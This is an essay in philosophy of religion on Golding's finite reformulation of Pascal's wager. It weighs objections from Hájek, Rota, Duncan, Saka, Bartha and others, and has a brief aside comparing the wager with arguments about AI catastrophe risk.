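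In return, Golding could explain why a person might be only moderately religious. If G is worth 1,000V, a practice that requires giving up a tenth of V is worthwhile only if it adds more than 1/10,000 to the person's chances. The first steps towards a religious life might add much more than that and the later ones less, so it could be reasonable to stop partway. This fits Golding's modest conclusion better than a lexical ordering does, and it also fits his comparison with the suitor, who values marriage on the same scale as what he gives up.

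Hájek constructs another version of the wager. He considers everyone, past, present and future, who gives God's existence a positive probability that isn't infinitely small. He then takes the most skeptical of them and makes the reward large enough that even this person should wager. The argument is valid, but he chose the size of the reward to get this result, and nothing about God or salvation supports that size.

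Golding needs a reason to think that G is worth more than 200V, even if he doesn't have to persuade the most skeptical person. The story of Jacob and Rachel doesn't provide one. Many decision theorists also treat the values assigned to G and V as a summary of which gambles a person would accept. In that case, saying that G is worth more than 200V means that the person would give up V for an extra 1/200 chance of G. Someone who isn't sure whether to make that trade won't learn the answer from the calculation.

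### Hájek's dilemma and Rota's threshold

Hájek thinks that no reformulation of the wager can succeed, because each will face a dilemma. Pascal regarded salvation as the best thing possible, so nothing could improve it, just as adding one to infinity leaves infinity. But an infinite reward also stays the same when multiplied by 1/2, so tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God is as good as wagering for God outright. If the reward does shrink when multiplied by a probability, then adding to it will also increase it, and salvation will no longer be the best thing possible. Even the lexical version has this problem, because we could add a third kind of value that outranks salvation as completely as salvation outranks earthly goods.

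Golding can accept that a finite G isn't the greatest value imaginable. This departs from Pascal, but Golding's argument doesn't depend on Pascal's theology. Jackson and Rogers defend their own version in the same way in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, saying that Hájek's complaint is more of a problem for Pascal's theology than for a reformulated wager. Golding can also deny that any real good corresponds to the third kind of value, because he believes that God is better in kind than any other possible being. Hájek's dilemma is therefore a much less serious problem for him than fanaticism or the difficulty of saying how much G is worth.

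Michael Rota's threshold of 1/2 avoids both of those problems. Rota (2016) argues in *A Better Version of Pascal's Wager* that it is rational for people who can rationally give Christianity at least that probability to commit to a Christian life, and irrational for them not to. This conclusion is stronger than Golding's but applies to fewer people.

With better odds, the relationship doesn't have to be worth as much. Suppose, for example, that a woman gives Christianity a probability of 1/2. She thinks that if it is true, she has a 1/2 chance of attaining a good relationship with God if she commits to it and a 1/4 chance if she doesn't. Committing raises her overall chance from 1/8 to 1/4, so the relationship has to be worth only eight times what she gives up. She could believe that without thinking that the relationship is better in kind than everything else.

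### Comparisons with AI risk

Some philosophers have compared Pascal's wager with arguments for prioritizing the risks of artificial intelligence. Hájek and Jackson cite Derek Leben, who argued in 2020 that AI research could lead to an infinite loss and that its risks therefore outweigh its benefits. If the loss were infinite, Duff's problem would return, since every policy that left some chance of catastrophe would be equally bad.

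The likeness is closer when the stakes are large but finite. Hájek and Jackson imagine a donor who can either save 1,000 people from malaria for certain or fund research into preventing unlikely catastrophes, which has a 1/10,000 chance of saving a billion people. The research has the higher expected value, at 100,000 lives.

People disagree about whether AI risk is a long shot of this sort. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely can support precautions for the same reason people buy fire insurance, without being a fanatic. But even if the catastrophe is likely, one donation may barely change its probability. The donor has to multiply the stakes by that change, and that change is often much harder to estimate than the probability of the catastrophe.

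## Rival gods and rival ways of life

A person considering Golding's bet also has to estimate how much their choice would change their chance of a good relationship with God. Rival gods complicate this estimate because some would grant the relationship to people who never lived religiously, or only to followers of another religion.

Because the prize in Golding's version is finite, rival gods and ways of life no longer tie, and a person can compare how likely each way of life is to secure G. Golding thinks this weakens the many-gods objection but doesn't remove it, because a religious life must still offer a better chance of securing G than its rivals do.

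### The god who rewards jumping

In the 2021 chapter, Golding suggests two ways to argue that the traditional God is more likely than the alternatives to provide the highest good. Perhaps only a supremely good and powerful being could provide a good that is better in kind than every other. Or perhaps the highest good is a relationship in which a person shares in the goodness of such a being. On either view, a god who rewards only people who jump three times every Tuesday couldn't provide the highest good.

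To some extent this redefines the prize. If G is a relationship with a supremely good God, no lesser god can grant it, just as only Rachel can give Jacob a marriage to Rachel. People are free to choose such a goal, but the jumping god might offer some other reward, and the definition doesn't show that this reward would be worth less than G. To show that, Golding has to rely on his claim that God, and therefore the relationship, is better in kind than anything else.

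Another possibility is that the supremely good God is the one who requires the jumping. Golding could reply that a good God wouldn't make so great a good depend on something so arbitrary. But critics make a similar complaint about the Torah's rituals, such as animal sacrifice. One answer Golding offers in the 1999 paper is that God may have commanded actions whose reasons we don't fully understand, and someone who jumps on Tuesdays could give the same answer.

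Evidence distinguishes keeping the Torah from jumping on Tuesdays better than the definition does. Jews have kept the Torah for centuries and have a tradition that God revealed it at Sinai in front of the whole people. Jumping on Tuesdays has no such tradition, and a god who rewards jumping seems no more likely than one who rewards standing still.

Other defenders of the wager have tried to exclude strange gods altogether. The philosopher Tom Morris suggests that only Christianity and modern atheism matter, because only they are live options for the person wagering. Golding rejects this in the 1996 review because a god might reward atheists even if nobody could take belief in that god seriously. He has more respect for Jeff Jordan's argument that a merely possible god has no probability.

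If the prize is finite, such a strong claim is unnecessary. Suppose G is worth 1,000V and jumping has a one-in-a-billion chance of securing it. The expected value of jumping is then a millionth of V, which is hardly worth the effort. On a lexical ordering, though, even this chance would outweigh any inconvenience unless an opposite possibility cancelled it exactly.

### A God who accepts everyone

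Golding called a God who grants infinite bliss to anyone the "most worrisome" rival for Pascal. George Schlesinger had argued that the traditional God is simpler than the alternatives and therefore more probable. Golding saw no reason to think that a God who accepts everyone is less simple than one who accepts only the devout.

To see how this rival affects the finite wager, divide the possibilities into three groups:

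- God grants G to everyone (probability q).
- Only followers of the chosen religion attain G (probability r).
- Only people who don't follow it attain G (probability s).

In the remaining cases, nobody attains G. A follower's chance is therefore q + r, and anyone else's is q + s. The difference is r − s, because q cancels. If the non-religious life also brings the lesser good V, the religious life is the better bet when:

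(r − s) × G > V

Suppose q is 0.05, r is 0.01 and s is 0.002. The chances of G are:

Following the religion: 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06

Not following it: 0.05 + 0.002 = 0.052

The religion adds 0.008 to a person's chance, so G has to be more than 125V. This threshold would be the same if q were 0.5. So Golding doesn't have to show that an all-accepting God is improbable, and the possibility of such a God doesn't by itself defeat the finite wager.

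Great confidence that God accepts everyone can still make the bet a poor one, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Someone who is 99% sure of it has at most 0.01 left for r. G would then have to be worth more than 100V for the bet to be worthwhile, even if s were zero and every remaining possibility favored the religion.

Golding's account of the relationship with God gives another reason to consider a religious life, even if God grants that relationship to everyone after death. Golding notes that most Jewish sources are concerned with bonding with God in this world. If religious people can attain some of the relationship now, they gain extra years of it.

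If the chance of attaining G is the same through the religious way of life (r) as through the non-religious one (s), the non-religious way is the better choice because it also offers V. This holds even on a lexical ordering, since the lesser good breaks the tie. If s is greater than r, the non-religious way is better even if V is worth nothing.

But s can be misleading, because it may combine possibilities that no one person could benefit from together. Suppose r is 0.01, and there is a 0.006 chance that only Christians attain G and a 0.006 chance that only Muslims do. These chances add up to 0.012, which is more than r. But nobody can be both a committed Christian and a committed Muslim, and either religion alone offers a smaller chance of G than the chosen one. The fair comparison is therefore between the chosen religion and the best single alternative.

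The philosopher Paul Bartha deals with the all-accepting God more drastically, while keeping the infinite reward. Graham Oppy explains the proposal in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*. Bartha measures each outcome relative to salvation, which counts as 1, and has people raise the probability of gods who are better bets until their probabilities settle. Suppose someone gives a probability of 1/2 to a jealous God, who saves only those who wager on him, and 1/2 to a God who saves everyone. A bet on the jealous God wins either way, so it is worth 1. A bet on the generous God is worth 1/2. The average is 3/4, and Bartha's rule gives the jealous God a new probability of:

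1/2 × 1 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3

Repeating the step brings the probability that God is jealous ever closer to 1, which removes the generous God from consideration. But the fact that one bet is safer doesn't seem to be evidence that God is jealous, and Oppy questions whether values alone can justify changing a probability. Golding's method does not change the probabilities.

### Skeptics and Buddhists

Paul Saka (2001) thinks that none of the usual replies to the many-gods objection succeed. In *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, he mainly criticizes Jordan, for considering only traditional religions, and Schlesinger, for appealing to simplicity. According to the abstract, he also rejects "miscellaneous defences of Pascal" by five other writers, including Golding, but his reason for rejecting Golding's is not in the abstract.

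Saka's article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't discuss Golding, but it describes two rivals that are good tests of his version of the wager. One is the "Professor's God", who rewards people who humbly remain skeptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who adopt theism out of self-interest. This God is a serious problem for Pascal's argument, because Pascal advises people to cultivate belief for the sake of a reward.

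Golding's seeker is in a better position, because someone can act on the assumption that God exists while still doubting it. A God who values intellectual honesty has no obvious reason to prefer a skeptic who never prays to an equally honest skeptic who does. If this God would accept both, the possibility belongs in q rather than s. Some risk remains, because years of practice might lead the seeker to believe without better evidence, or this God might dislike any religious calculation.

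The other rival is an atheistic form of Buddhism. In the encyclopedia's version, people attain nirvana if they clear their minds, and fail if they fill them with thoughts and desires, such as belief in God. No god gives this reward, so it doesn't help Golding to argue that only a supreme being could provide G, and he needs to show instead that nirvana is worth less than G.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.02 chance that this kind of Buddhism is true and that practicing it would bring her nirvana. Call the value of nirvana N. With the earlier figures for q and r, and ignoring the ordinary goods in each life, her options are worth:

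Following the theistic religion: 0.06 × G

Practicing Buddhism: (0.05 × G) + (0.02 × N)

Buddhism is the better bet if 0.02N is greater than 0.01G, that is, if nirvana is worth more than half as much as G.

Golding's analogy with Jacob and Rachel can't show whether a relationship with God is more valuable than nirvana, because nirvana isn't a relationship. Someone who thinks that craving causes suffering might value the end of craving above any relationship, even one with God. Golding can reply that nothing people could have apart from God compares with sharing in God's goodness, but a Buddhist has no reason to accept this view of the highest good. His argument therefore gives people a reason to choose a relationship with God over nirvana only if they already share his values to some extent.

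### What God might require

A more general worry is that people who are unsure whether God exists should be equally unsure what God wants. Duncan (2018), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, uses this to argue against finite versions of the wager. He represents the value of salvation by an arbitrarily large finite number, so the choice depends on whether a God who saves only Christians is more probable than one who saves only skeptics, which he argues nobody can tell.

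Duncan first argues that a morally perfect God wouldn't deny people salvation because of morally innocent beliefs. The philosopher Philip Quinn had answered a similar complaint by arguing that nobody deserves an infinite reward, so God wrongs no one by withholding it. Golding accepted this answer in 1996. Duncan responds with the example of a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every child except one with red hair. The teacher has acted arbitrarily, even though none of the children deserved candy.

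Duncan concludes that both exclusive gods are very unlikely, each with a probability of at most a small fraction of 1%. He doesn't put them at zero, because his moral argument could be mistaken. Scripture gives the Christian God some advantage, though Duncan considers it very weak evidence, partly because people who hadn't witnessed the events wrote the Gospels decades later. The skeptics' God has a moral advantage, because people who withhold belief when the evidence is insufficient, as the wager assumes it is, are respecting the evidence, so rewarding them is less arbitrary than rewarding believers. Duncan thinks nobody can weigh these considerations precisely enough to tell which God is more probable.

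This argument is strong against a wager on belief but weaker against Golding's wager. A relationship requires two willing parties, so a God who has no close bond with someone who never wanted one isn't like the teacher with the candy. Golding's seeker can also withhold belief as carefully as any skeptic, and so has the same claim to a reward for respecting the evidence. The God who favors skeptics then has no moral advantage to offset even weak evidence from scripture.

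Duncan's moral argument still has some force here, because many people sincerely seek God in other religions, and a good God would probably not turn them all away. The more convincing someone finds this argument, the more probability they should move from r to q, which may make the difference between r and s very small. If the difference is 0.001%, or one in 100,000, G has to be more than 100,000V.

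Duncan can choose a number large enough to outweigh this, because he uses the number only to model the idea that salvation is incomparably good. Oppy objects to such finite versions because nothing favors one assignment of values over another. Golding has the same difficulty if he puts G on an ordinary scale. If he ranks G lexically, so that no amount of other goods can outweigh it, even the smallest difference between r and s decides the choice. Duncan's point that nobody can measure such differences then becomes more damaging.

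Rota's threshold makes these fine comparisons unnecessary, because someone who gives Christianity a probability of at least 1/2 has at most 1/2 left for all its rivals together. Someone who gives G a probability of only 1/100 has to think much harder about the alternatives.

### Choosing among religions

Even if some religious life is a better bet than none, a person still has to choose which one. In the 2021 chapter, Golding suggests choosing the religion that seems most likely to be true on other grounds. If several are equally plausible ways to reach the highest good, choosing any of them is equally reasonable, and more reasonable than choosing none.

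The 1999 paper makes the case for Judaism. Golding argues that the relationship with God needs a community that shares God's projects, because nobody could achieve it alone. In his view, the Torah is both the way to the relationship and part of it, because God shows love for the community by giving it the Torah. As evidence, Golding cites the tradition of a revelation at Sinai and the reports of Jews who say they have attained some of the relationship by keeping the Torah. He argues that modern science, biblical criticism and the success of Christianity don't conclusively disprove that God gave the Torah or that it still applies.

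Some readers will ask why the God of all humanity would choose one people. Golding replies that God may have chosen the Jews as a step towards the same relationship with everyone, or may have given different peoples different missions. He also points out that Judaism accepts converts. These replies show that the idea of a chosen people is coherent, but the bet also requires Judaism to offer a better chance of G than its rivals.

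In a footnote, Golding allows that other religions might lead to the relationship with God but says that, given the Jewish conception of it, keeping the Torah is the more plausible way. This is nearly true by definition, since he describes keeping the Torah as part of the relationship. A Christian could say the same of a relationship that includes faith in Christ. Someone undecided between the two religions has to consider both how valuable each relationship would be and how likely God is to offer it.

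Golding's argument is also stronger for Jews than for people who would have to convert. He says that Jewish sources allow non-Jews a good relationship with God, based on a universal moral code, but not the communal bond. He ranks that bond above any amount of the goods people can have independently of a good relationship with God. But a non-Jew's good relationship with God isn't one of those goods, so Golding would need a further argument to show that the communal bond is worth vastly more than that relationship.

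Golding defends religious pluralism, by which he means that different religions can be rationally defensible for different people even if the religions make conflicting claims. A Jewish woman might reasonably judge that Judaism gives her the best chance of a good relationship with God, while her Muslim neighbor reasonably judges the same about Islam. Their religions can't both be right where they conflict. Golding also doesn't think that people can reasonably adopt any religion on a whim, because a person's idea of God may be incoherent, or their practice may not be the most plausible way to reach their goal.

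Lebens (2020), in *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends*, argues that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for ignoring all religions but one. This leads to a similar variety of wagers, with a Jewish Pascal, a Christian Pascal, a Muslim Pascal and others. Golding's approach doesn't require anyone to ignore the alternatives. His religious Jew can regard Christianity and Islam as live possibilities and still think that the Torah offers the best chance.

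Golding advises readers to follow whichever religion seems most rational and coherent to them. Bolos objects that coherence gives them no real way to choose between equally coherent religions, and he thinks the advice brings them no closer to the truth. He is right that coherence isn't enough, since a carefully plotted novel can be coherent too. But Golding also requires some evidence, and his wager depends on a judgment about which religion offers the best chance of G.

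The objection is most troubling when applied to that judgment. Golding's evidence for Judaism is a long tradition and reports of religious experience, and Christians and Muslims can point to similar evidence. Someone who rates their own religion's chances above the others' only because they grew up with it may be making the same mistake as Golding's suitor when he is deluded about his chances.
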